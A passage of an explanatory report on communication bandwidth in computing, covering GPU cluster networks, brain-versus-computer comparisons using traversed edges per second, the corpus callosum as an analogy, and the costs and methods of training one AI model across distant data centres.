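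Network failures also waste computing time. Suppose each GPU's cable to its first switch fails once in five years on average. Patel and Nishball calculate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. If the cluster saves its progress every 100 steps and each step takes 2 seconds, a failure can destroy 198 seconds of work. That is up to 13% of those 26 minutes, not counting the time to restart. They estimate that a cluster relying on these saves would spend more time restarting than training. Most leading laboratories instead have a spare server copy the lost data directly from other GPUs. This takes about 1.6 seconds and loses at most one step, which reduces the loss to about 0.2%.

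This cost grows with the size of the cluster, even if bandwidth per GPU stays constant, because more cables fail. Better software is effective at reducing it.

### When designers put the network first

Some supercomputer designers did set out to make communication the priority. John McCalpin, who worked on several of these projects, tells their history in *Why don't we talk about bisection bandwidth any more?* (2022), from the University of Texas at Austin. A 2002 report for the US government distinguished "type T" machines, for transistor, which gathered as much cheap arithmetic as possible, from "type C" machines, for communication, which had the tightest integration and the best interconnect. The Tera MTA was an important influence. It had no fast local memory to hold data for reuse. Its data was spread across the whole machine, and its processors were designed to tolerate the wait for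 it.

In such a machine, almost every memory access is also a network access, so the network has to be nearly as good as the memory. The claim about communication costs applies best to this kind of computer.

The report led to a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that ran from 2002 to 2010 and cost more than $600 million. In its last phase, Cray and IBM each received between $200 million and $250 million. Cray's funding covered only an interconnect, for use with standard processors. IBM built both a processor and a network chip, but withdrew from the large machine meant to demonstrate them. McCalpin suspects, without inside knowledge, that the machine needed more money than the budget allowed. IBM sold only a few small systems with the new network. Cray's interconnect reached the market, and he considers it reasonably good.

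McCalpin partly blames the buyers. Many users said they needed more bandwidth, but few bought the machines that offered it. Most eventually worked around the shortage by improving their software or changing their approach, and a smaller number gave up on larger calculations. This supports the earlier point that a large communication budget doesn't prove that the task requires it. It also shows that working around a poor network can take years, and that some users never manage it.

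His other explanation is technical. To keep a link full, a processor needs enough requests in progress to cover the delay. On a 200-gigabit network with a delay of 800 nanoseconds, that means 20,000 bytes in transit, but a single core of the processors he describes can have only about 1,000 bytes of requests outstanding. Getting the request from the core to the network card takes some 300 to 400 of those 800 nanoseconds. McCalpin thinks a redesigned processor could cut that step to 20 nanoseconds or less. Until then, he argues, extremely high bisection bandwidth is mostly wasted.

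GPUs keep far more requests under way than the processors he was writing about, and AI companies have since created the market he couldn't find. In early 2026, NVIDIA took in as much from networking every four days as DARPA's programme spent in a decade.

### Rack-scale links and optics built into switches

NVIDIA's older servers joined eight GPUs with NVLink, while its NVL72 racks join 72. Traffic that used to cross the data-centre network can now stay on copper cables inside the rack. Each GPU of the 2025 generation has nine times as much bandwidth over those cables as over the data-centre network.

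These racks have probably raised the network's share of the price. Tom's Hardware attributes the jump in networking revenue in mid-2025 largely to NVL72 systems, and networking's share rose from 13% to 20% within a year. Part of that rise may be due to accounting. If NVIDIA used to count the NVLink switches inside eight-GPU servers as computing and now counts the separate switches in a rack as networking, the share would rise even if customers spent no more on communication. The share also rose in the quarter to July 2025 because sales of one GPU to China fell by $4 billion. Neither effect would easily explain why networking revenue tripled in the year to April 2026 while computing revenue grew by 77%.

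The effect on power is smaller. Karfakis and colleagues give 64 picojoules per byte for links between A100s. At that rate, a GPU would use 58 watts in the 2025 generation and 96 in Vera Rubin to send data at full speed within its rack, though newer links probably need less energy per byte. Even 96 watts is under 8% of what an H100 and its share of the server draw, and newer GPUs draw more. The links use more power in total than earlier ones did, but they carry far more data, and copper uses less power than optics would over the same distance.

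Co-packaged optics, which are built into the switch package, reduce the network's power use. In an ordinary switch, signals travel across a circuit board to a transceiver plugged into the front, and driving them that far takes power. Placing the optics beside the switch chip shortens the path. In the H100 cluster, transceivers add up to about 750 watts to each switch, or 6.1 megawatts across the four-island design's 8,100 switches. Eliminating that power use entirely would save about 4% of the cluster's electricity, plus a little more at the GPU end. The real saving must be smaller, because the lasers and receivers still use power.

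Copper already offers part of the same saving. Patel and Nishball describe a layout that puts the first switch in the same rack as its GPUs, replacing 98,304 transceivers with copper cables, which are cheaper and fail less often. But GPUs in different servers more often have to communicate through several switches, which slows exchanges in which every GPU sends data to every other.

Demand for very large networks may also weaken. Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that companies have learned to get better models from smarter training rather than ever larger machines. In data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, he sees moderately sized models training for hours or days on moderately sized clusters. He concludes that networks won't need to grow as much in the near future, and that this makes co-packaged optics less urgent. Smaller clusters need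 fewer tiers of switches, so the network would account for a smaller share of both price and power.

Lockwood used to support large training runs at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data-storage company. He describes his talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion, and two dozen runs may not represent what the largest laboratories do. Microsoft is still building sites that join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network. He attributes this mostly to decisions made when GPT-4 was new. But he points out that several separate clusters are easier and cheaper to build than one large cluster with the same number of GPUs, so any owner who can divide the work among them can save money.

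## Comparing brains and computers by communication

Comparing how much a brain and a supercomputer communicate requires a rate that applies to both, because the share of a budget spent on communication doesn't measure the amount. The best-known candidate is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the score used by the Graph 500 benchmark. Computer scientists created Graph 500 because benchmarks such as LINPACK mostly measure arithmetic.

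A graph in this sense is a set of points, called vertices, and the lines that join them, called edges. AI Impacts lists the steps of the test:

1. The computer generates a long random list of edges and builds a graph from it.
2. It picks 64 vertices at random as starting points.
3. From each one it runs a breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their unvisited neighbours, and so on until there is nothing left to reach. For each vertex it records the neighbour from which the search arrived.
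4. It checks that the record describes a correct search.

The score is the number of edges in the searched part of the graph divided by the search time. The graph has 16 edges per vertex, and because the edges are random, most of them lead to data on another node in a large machine. The processor does almost no work on the data when it arrives. Matrix multiplication is nearly the opposite, because it reuses each number many times.

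As of June 2026, the latest list on the Graph 500 website was from November 2025. NVIDIA came first with 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 H100s in a Dallas data centre to search a graph of 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges. At that speed, a search takes about 85 milliseconds. The previous leader was Fugaku. Its operator, RIKEN (2025), reported in June 2025 that Fugaku had reached 204 trillion TEPS and won for the eleventh consecutive time.

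NVIDIA's program sends small messages to wherever the data is stored and does the work there, so the data doesn't have to move. It groups the messages to use the network efficiently. Programmers had long done this on ordinary processors with hundreds of threads sending messages at once, but NVIDIA's program uses hundreds of thousands of threads on the GPUs.

Scores per node vary widely. The table includes one computer from Graph 500's ranking by energy use, *November 2025 Green* (2025), and two from an earlier Graph 500 list.

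| Machine | Nodes | Edges in the graph | Trillion TEPS | Billion TEPS per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-HNU | 1 | 1.1 billion | 1.8 | 1,845 |
| Wuhan Supercomputer | 252 | 35 trillion | 115 | 458 |
| H100 cluster | just over 1,000 | 35 trillion | 410 | about 400 |
| Fugaku (earlier result) | 152,064 | 70 trillion | 139 | 0.9 |

The last column isn't a fair comparison, because the nodes are very different machines. The single computer uses no network, and every edge it follows is a memory access. TEPS therefore measures memory and network performance together. The single computer draws only 83 watts, which works out to 45 picojoules per edge. Patel and Nishball's figures imply 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the H100 cluster would use about 30,000 picojoules per edge, on a graph 33,000 times larger.

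### The brain's score

A brain can't run Graph 500, but it is a network that sends signals along links. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, announced an estimate by AI Impacts that treats each synapse as an edge and each spike reaching it as a traversal:

$$\text{TEPS} \approx (1.8\text{–}3.2)\times10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times (0.1\text{–}2)\ \text{spikes per second} = (0.18\text{–}6.4)\times10^{14}$$

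The brain's estimated performance is 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best computer of 2014 on this measure, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 23 trillion, near the bottom of that range. AI Impacts concluded that if communication is the main bottleneck for brains and for hardware that reproduces them, existing computers could probably already match a brain, or at least reach a thirtieth of its performance. The H100 cluster's performance is 23 times the low estimate and about two thirds of the high one.

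TEPS is appealing partly because spikes are easier to count than computations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activity, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. These estimates come from many authors who disagree about what to model. The TEPS range spans only a factor of 36, but it comes from a single method and leaves out any error in the method itself.

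### How alike are spikes and edges?

The firing rate accounts for most of the factor of 36, because it varies 20-fold while the number of synapses varies less than twofold. Lennie's energy budget allows about one spike every six seconds, which would put the brain at 30 to 53 trillion TEPS. The four spikes a second that Howarth and colleagues assumed for rats would put it at 720 to 1,280 trillion, which is above the top of the range and well above the H100 cluster's figure.

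The rate also has to be averaged over synapses, but AI Impacts averages it over neurons. Suppose half of all neurons have 2,000 output synapses and fire once every two seconds, while the other half have 6,000 and fire three times every two seconds. Multiplying the average number of synapses (4,000) by the average firing rate (once a second) gives 4,000 deliveries per neuron per second, but the true figure is 5,000. AI Impacts acknowledges this gap and assumes it is small.

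A spike and an edge traversal may also carry different amounts of information. One researcher at AI Impacts expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two. More precise timing adds information slowly, since doubling the number of distinguishable moments adds only one bit. However, a computer usually has to send a label with each message to identify the vertex it concerns, and with 2.2 trillion vertices a label takes 41 bits. An axon needs no label because it always leads to the same synapses.

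The benchmark also overstates how much communication computers do. A breadth-first search needs to find only one route to each vertex, so fast programs stop checking a vertex's edges once they find a route to it, but the score still counts the edges they skipped. A program that simulated a brain couldn't skip edges this way, because every spike that reaches a neuron can affect whether it fires.

However, a simulation could save a lot of network traffic another way. A neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses. If most of those synapses are on the same few nodes, the computer can send one message to each node and make the copies there. The brain's 18 to 640 trillion deliveries a second come from only about 10 to 200 billion spikes. AI Impacts describes its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of connections and firing. That is reasonable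 for memory and network traffic combined, but network traffic alone could be much smaller.

In 2014 the largest benchmark graph had about 20 times as many vertices as the brain has neurons, but each vertex had an average of only 32 links, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. AI Impacts argues that the number of edges matters most, and the brain has 5 to 9 times as many as the graph in the H100 run. It also expects random edges to be a particularly hard case, so the brain's many local connections should make its traffic easier to handle. Rent exponents measured in human brains are well below 1, which supports this.

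TEPS also doesn't show whether a machine can meet deadlines. A search of a random graph takes perhaps ten rounds, which would make each round of the H100 run last roughly 8 milliseconds. A simulation that ran as fast as a real brain might have to exchange spikes every millisecond. Each exchange would carry far less data than a round of the search, but the benchmark doesn't measure how quickly a machine can complete a small exchange.

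These errors go in both directions, and several could exceed a factor of two. The comparison is good enough to show that the largest computers move signals at roughly the brain's rate, but not to show which of them, if any, was the first to match it.

### The price forecast

AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain's rate would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years. At that pace, the cost would fall to $100 an hour, the price of a well-paid human, in about 7 years from the low figure (a 47-fold improvement) or about 13 years from the high one (a 1,700-fold improvement). The summary of the estimate rounds this to 7 to 14 years, which puts the forecast between 2022 and 2028 or 2029.

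The next table checks it against two machines, spreading the purchase price over three years, as AI Impacts did for supercomputers. Fugaku cost about $1 billion, including related development. The H100 cluster's price is a rough calculation from Patel and Nishball's figures for servers and electricity, and excludes the building and most of the network.

| | Price per billion TEPS per hour | Brain, low estimate | Brain, high estimate |
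|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | $0.26 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | $0.19 | $3,400 | $119,000 |
| H100 cluster, November 2025 | $0.033 | $600 | $21,000 |
| Forecast trend, November 2025 | $0.0006 | $11 | $400 |

The price fell about eightfold in ten and a half years, while the forecast trend implied a fall of more than 400-fold. At the actual pace, a tenfold improvement takes about 12 years rather than the forecast four. Matching even the low estimate for the brain was forecast to fall below $100 an hour around 2022, but it still cost several times that in late 2025.

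Record-breaking machines aren't necessarily the cheapest, so the forecast may have done somewhat better than this. The Wuhan machine would need about 39 of its 252 nodes to reach 18 trillion TEPS. A total budget of $100 an hour over three years would allow up to $67,000 per node, which is not an absurd price for a server with A100 GPUs. But those 39 nodes would have to store at least five times as many edges as the whole machine did in its benchmark run. Any price based on TEPS alone leaves out the memory needed to hold the brain's connections. AI Impacts did say it was fairly unsure of the growth rate.

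### From communication to computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considers four methods for estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities. One of them, the communication method, takes the brain's signalling rate as evidence about its computing power. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

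One estimate of the brain's computing speed multiplies its TEPS by supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS, which gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another compares the brain with the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The first estimate implies a ratio of roughly 500 operations per edge. The ratio is about 2,200 for Fugaku, based on its LINPACK speed, and about 20,000 for the H100 cluster, based on its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Using the H100 cluster's ratio raises the first estimate for the same brain to between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

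This method has a serious weakness, because it assumes that brains evolved to have a similar ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers. A supercomputer's ratio depends on what its buyers wanted and could afford, and companies that train AI models want a lot of arithmetic. If the brain communicates a lot for each computation, as Levy and Calvert's energy figures suggest, the method overestimates the brain's computing power.

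Carlsmith gives the method little weight. He says its estimates may prove informative, but he hasn't vetted them and includes the method mostly to prompt further work. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough with the right software. He bases this main conclusion mostly on estimates of what it takes to model the brain's mechanisms, from which he finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

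Communication still limits how far his conclusion applies in practice, because he assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. He mentions Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The standard H100 for eight-GPU servers has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much data would take 125,000 of them, about 15 times as many as NVIDIA used for its record.

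### The link between the two halves of the brain

A total for the whole brain doesn't show how much traffic would have to cross a network if the brain were split between two places. One natural place to divide it is between the left and right halves of the cortex, which exchange signals mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick band of white matter. The capacity of the corpus callosum is therefore roughly the cortex's bisection bandwidth. The figures below are rough arithmetic on textbook values, not a published estimate.

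Anatomists usually estimate that the human corpus callosum has about 200 million axons. The calculation uses AI Impacts' range of firing rates. Experiments on sensory neurons have often found that each spike carries between one and a few bits. The maximum is higher, since a spike can carry about 10 bits if the neuron fires twice a second and every millisecond of timing matters.

| Case | Spikes per axon per second | Bits per spike | Total traffic |
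|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 1 | 20 megabits per second |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 600 megabits per second |
| High | 2 | 10 | 4 gigabits per second |
| No compression, one bit per axon per millisecond | any | not applicable | 200 gigabits per second |

The axons run in both directions, so each direction carries about half of the total. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second could handle the low case but only a fifth of the middle one. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which businesses can readily buy, could more than handle the high case. Even without compression, the traffic would use only an eighth of the network bandwidth of a single 2025-generation GPU.

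The delay between the two halves of the brain is also unremarkable. A sheathed axon a thousandth of a millimetre thick conducts at about 6 metres per second, so a signal takes around 20 milliseconds to travel the 12 centimetres from one half to the other. Light in glass fibre covers 4,000 kilometres in that time. Real cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, but two machines 1,000 kilometres apart could still exchange messages in less than 20 milliseconds. The thickest callosal axons conduct several times faster, so some signals would arrive later over the network than they do in the brain.

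An ordinary commercial line between two cities, then, plausibly has enough bandwidth and low enough latency to replace the corpus callosum. This is because only about one in 50 of the cortex's roughly 10 billion neurons sends an axon across it. Cutting the brain between front and back, or dividing it into a thousand pieces, would sever far more connections.

### What happens when surgeons cut it

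Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Patients may have trouble speaking at first, or find their hands working against each other, but most recover well enough to walk, talk and reason much as before. It can be hard to tell in conversation that they have had the operation.

From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found deficits by showing information to only one half of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and receives what the eyes see to the right of centre. If a word such as "key" appeared briefly on the left, the patient would say nothing had been there, yet the left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out a key by touch. Patients also struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same when each half saw only one.

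Cutting the corpus callosum preserves what either half of the brain can do alone, but disables tasks that need information from both. Information can often still pass between the halves through outside cues. For example, a patient may move their head or say something aloud, and the other half receives the cue through the eyes or ears. These cues carry a tiny fraction of the data that the corpus callosum did, but they can be enough when the missing information is a single answer.

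This evidence is limited because the operation leaves deeper connections intact, and some surgeons also leave part of the corpus callosum in place. The two halves of each patient's brain had also spent years learning together before the surgery, so the results concern a trained system that loses a link. People born without a corpus callosum provide some evidence about learning without one. They often combine information from the two sides better than surgical patients do, though many have other difficulties. In both groups, each half still has billions of densely wired neurons, so their brains are a much better model for two large data centres than for thousands of home computers.

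## Training one model across distant data centres

Engineers who train a model in two data centres can choose what crosses the cable between them, whereas anatomy determines which signals cross the corpus callosum. There are four main ways to divide the training work, and the most demanding can require 200 times as much traffic between the sites as the least demanding.

Each training step processes a batch of text, usually millions of tokens. Every token passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer has its own parameters. The computer then works back through the layers to calculate the gradient. In standard training, the next step can't begin until the computer has updated the parameters.

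### What crosses the network in one step

In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites work separately until the end of each step, when they add their gradients together and apply the same update to every copy.

The other methods are forms of model parallelism, which divides the model itself. Pipeline parallelism gives each site a run of consecutive layers. Each site sends its results for each token to the next site, which sends back corrections. Tensor parallelism splits individual tables of parameters across machines, which must then combine partial results after every one or two multiplications. Expert parallelism suits models whose layers contain many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It places different experts on different machines, so a token's data may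 have to travel between machines at every layer.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method creates. The table applies them to two sites training a model with 80 billion parameters in 100 layers, on batches of 4 million tokens. Each token is represented by 10,000 two-byte numbers. The link between the sites carries 3.2 terabits per second, the rate of a 120-kilometre connection described in *GeoPipe* (2025). The expert row assumes a larger version of the model in which each token uses one expert per layer.

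| Method | Numbers sent each way per step | Sending time | Exchanges in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 40 billion | 0.2 seconds | 2 |
| Data | 80 billion | 0.4 seconds | 1 |
| Expert | 2 trillion | 10 seconds | about 200 |
| Tensor | 8 trillion | 40 seconds | about 200 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 4,096 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need 1.2 seconds to compute this step. Data and pipeline traffic could fit within that time, but expert and tensor traffic could not. More bandwidth would not fully solve the problem, because with a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds, 200 exchanges in sequence take at least 2 seconds.

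NVIDIA recommends the same division. Its software keeps tensor and expert parallelism inside a site, along with context parallelism, which splits a long text among machines. It uses data or pipeline parallelism between sites.

Pipelines also leave stages idle. If a whole batch moved through eight stages together, only one stage would be working at any time. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches that follow one another. With P stages and m microbatches, each stage is idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, which is 18% for eight stages and 32 microbatches. A newer schedule fills this idle time by postponing part of the backward calculation, but it needs about twice as much memory.

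Large training runs combine several ways of splitting work across chips. According to *Agora* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s using tensor, pipeline, context and data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3's developers did not use tensor parallelism and relied on pipeline parallelism and 64-way expert parallelism.

Data parallelism has another advantage over long distances, because its traffic depends on the size of the model, not the size of the batch. Doubling the batch doubles the computing in each step, but the gradient that has to be sent stays the same size. With the other methods, doubling the batch also doubles the traffic.

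### Adding up the gradients

An all-reduce is an exchange after which every node holds the sum of all the nodes' numbers. A common version arranges the nodes in a ring:

1. Each of the N nodes divides its gradient into N equal pieces.
2. In every round, each node sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds, each node holds one piece of the final sum.
3. The nodes pass the finished pieces around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until all of them have the whole sum.

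Each node sends 2(N − 1) pieces. If the gradient has size S, each link has bandwidth B and each hop has latency L, the exchange takes

$$T = 2(N-1)L + \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\cdot\frac{S}{B}$$

With two nodes, each node sends an amount of data equal to one gradient. With 23 nodes, each sends 1.91 times that amount, and the multiple stays below 2 however many nodes are added. Latency, however, keeps growing with the number of nodes. At a millisecond per hop, it is 44 milliseconds for 23 nodes and 2 seconds for 1,000.

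Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that if N nodes do the adding themselves, they must send at least 2(N − 1) messages for each parameter. At least N − 1 messages are needed before any node can have the total, and the other N − 1 nodes must then each receive a message. Switches that add the numbers passing through them can cut the traffic roughly in half.

A site with many copies of the model can send one combined gradient over the long link instead of one per copy. In the version NVIDIA uses, the GPUs at each site add up their gradients, the sites exchange the totals, and each site then distributes the result internally.

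### The limits inside one cluster

The network inside a single data centre can also limit training. To finish a larger run in the same time, a company needs more GPUs, but each step still has a limited amount of text to divide among them. Each GPU gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, so it does less arithmetic for each byte it moves.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled distributed training for dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, and for sparse networks, which use only some of their expert subnetworks for each token. They assumed a three-month training run, 20 tokens per parameter, and H100 GPUs in groups of eight, with InfiniBand linking the groups. They also assumed that GPUs never fail and that experts are always equally busy, so the results are optimistic in those respects. They set the limit on scaling at the point where GPUs fall below 80% of the speed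 that one can sustain alone.

| Hardware | Limit for dense models, FLOP | Limit for sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The older A100 has a dense limit of 3 × 10²⁸, slightly higher than the H100's, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100.

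A company could go past this bandwidth limit by buying more GPUs and using them less efficiently. It could not do the same with latency. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives a second limit from the fact that some operations have to happen in sequence. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with batches of B tokens it needs 20N/B steps. In each step, every layer does two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least a time t, and the run lasts a time D, then

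$$N \le \frac{D\,B}{80 \times \text{layers} \times t}$$

If training lasts three months, each batch has 4 million tokens, the model has 120 layers and each matrix multiplication takes 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has just under 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take nearly 2 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each, and about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

The formula also shows why nobody spreads tensor parallelism between cities. If t were 10 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, the largest model would have about 330 billion parameters, and training it would take only about 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known training run in 2024 used several times as much compute.

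Both limits depend heavily on batch size. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, which doubles the largest possible model and quadruples the computation that can go into it. But a gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and once the sample is large enough, adding more text hardly improves the estimate. In one theory that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a batch of a certain size makes half as much progress per step as an infinite batch would, and one ten times larger makes 91% as much. The critical batch size is the size at which returns start to diminish sharply.

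The critical batch size seems to grow as models improve, but nobody is sure how fast. The baseline bandwidth limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP assumes slow growth. Using a faster rate from a 2024 study, Epoch AI raises the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A rate reported by DeepSeek raises it to 3 × 10³³, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The estimated limit for the same H100s therefore varies by a factor of 150,000, depending on the assumed growth rate. This makes the baseline a poor guide to what the hardware can do, though it is still a warning about current training methods.

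Training runs are getting close to the baseline limit. The largest known run in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 40th of the limit. If runs keep growing at the historical rate of four to five times a year, the largest would use around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in autumn 2026 and reach the limit in late 2027 or early 2028.

Planned data centres suggest a similar date. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate, the site could do 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Its racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight, so its own limit is probably higher, though faster arithmetic tends to lower it.

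### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Limits on electricity may force companies to train across several sites before limits on data movement do. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example with 10 gigawatts, roughly the power of all the NVIDIA AI chips in use at the end of 2024. In the example, data centres sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects them. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data, a method called data parallelism.

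The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion. The main figures follow from the inputs:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 GPUs | 10 GW ÷ 196 kW | 51,000 |
| Total computation | racks × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s × 30% utilisation × 100 days | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
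| Computing time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Gradient | 72 trillion numbers × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 milliseconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |

An exchange therefore takes 216 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 220. This agrees with the all-reduce formula, in which each site sends 1.91 times the gradient's size, half in each direction around the ring, so each link carries just under one gradient's worth of data each way. If computing stopped during exchanges, they would add about 4.5 days to a 100-day run.

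The weakest input is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each step would take 0.27 seconds to compute, and the exchanges would lengthen training by up to 79%. Extra bandwidth could not reduce that below 9%, because it would not shorten the 24 milliseconds of travel time.

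The design also assumes that each site can coordinate its own GPUs. That is a substantial assumption for a run larger than the baseline limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although the much larger batches and newer racks make it more plausible.

### What the $410 million leaves out

Burying the fibre would cost about $256 million, the fibre itself $32 million and the switches $117 million. The total is $405 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of $410 million, but the list of equipment is incomplete.

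The cost list omits transceivers. Each link carries 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, and each channel needs a transceiver at each end, so the whole ring needs 345,000. At an assumed price of $10,000 each for long-distance models, they would cost nearly $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as everything on the list combined.

The design has 236 switches at each site, which provide just enough ports for the two long links and leave none for connecting those links to the GPUs. Doubling the number of switches would cost about another $120 million.

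Epoch AI excludes amplifiers, which boost the light along the way, and estimates that they would add $2.4 million to $4.8 million. That looks too low for the whole cable. Each fibre needs its own amplifiers, typically about every 80 kilometres, so 120 pairs of fibres would need some 14,000 of them, and the estimate implies a price of no more than about $330 each. If the estimate was meant for a single pair, the total for all 120 pairs is between $290 million and $580 million.

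With these additions the network costs about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI says it would add less than 1% to the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, but the figure is probably nearer 5%. The racks cost another $150 billion, so the network is only about 2% of the whole project. The conclusion that a company able to afford the GPUs could afford the fibre would hold even if the network cost ten times as much.

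Performance is harder to check. NVIDIA says ordinary data-centre switches, which can store little data while it waits to be sent, are unsuitable for long links. It sells an alternative that, in its own tests between sites 10 kilometres apart, completed all-reduces at up to 1.9 times the bandwidth. If the ring achieved only half its planned bandwidth, each exchange would take about 410 milliseconds, or 9% of the computing time. *GeoPipe*, however, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical.

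### What companies have done so far

In the clearest published test, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre and then on the same number split equally between two. The two were in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and a message took 21 milliseconds to travel from one to the other and back. The GPUs ran at 51% of their peak speed in one data centre and 49% in two, so the split reduced throughput by about 4%.

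NVIDIA doesn't give the link's bandwidth or say how long the run lasted, and it had already released the finished model in 2024. So the result is good evidence that distance alone doesn't have to slow training much, but weaker evidence that such a run could be kept going for months.

Google has trained commercial models across multiple data centres. It said in 2023 that it had done so for its first Gemini Ultra model, and it later used data parallelism between buildings for Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that the Gemini 2.5 run used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 chips each, probably in two to four nearby buildings, with a total power of 20 to 200 megawatts.

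Training across several buildings has since become routine at the largest scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) treats the use of several buildings as inevitable for a cluster of that size. Its method keeps each copy of the model within one building or part of one, so only data-parallel traffic crosses between buildings, where bandwidth is 2.8 times scarcer.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that dedicated fibre will let the sites work on a single training job, and gives land and power as the reasons for building so far apart. Microsoft still keeps distances short within each site, where GPUs exchange the most data. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes stacking racks on two floors to shorten the cables.

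Neither announcement names a model trained across both states. The Wisconsin site officially began operating in June 2026 (ServerNews, *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026), seven months after Microsoft announced the connection.

Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, October 2026) reported on a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one GPU cluster. The same month, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* described training a small model across three supercomputers, using a method that exchanges less than a full gradient per step. The results were worse than those from training in one place.

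Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites than the training described so far. The model attempts many tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. One site can run the attempts while another adjusts the parameters. The sites then mostly exchange finished attempts and updated parameters.

*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with two data centres. When every GPU making attempts fetched the new parameters over the long link, each waited 7.8 seconds. When only the first two GPUs used the link and the others copied from them, those two waited 2.5 seconds and the others waited hardly any longer than they would have with a local source. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of AI companies' computing, so these companies may be able to spread much of their work across distant data centres without solving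 the harder problem of sharing gradients at every step.

### Why a company might still prefer one campus

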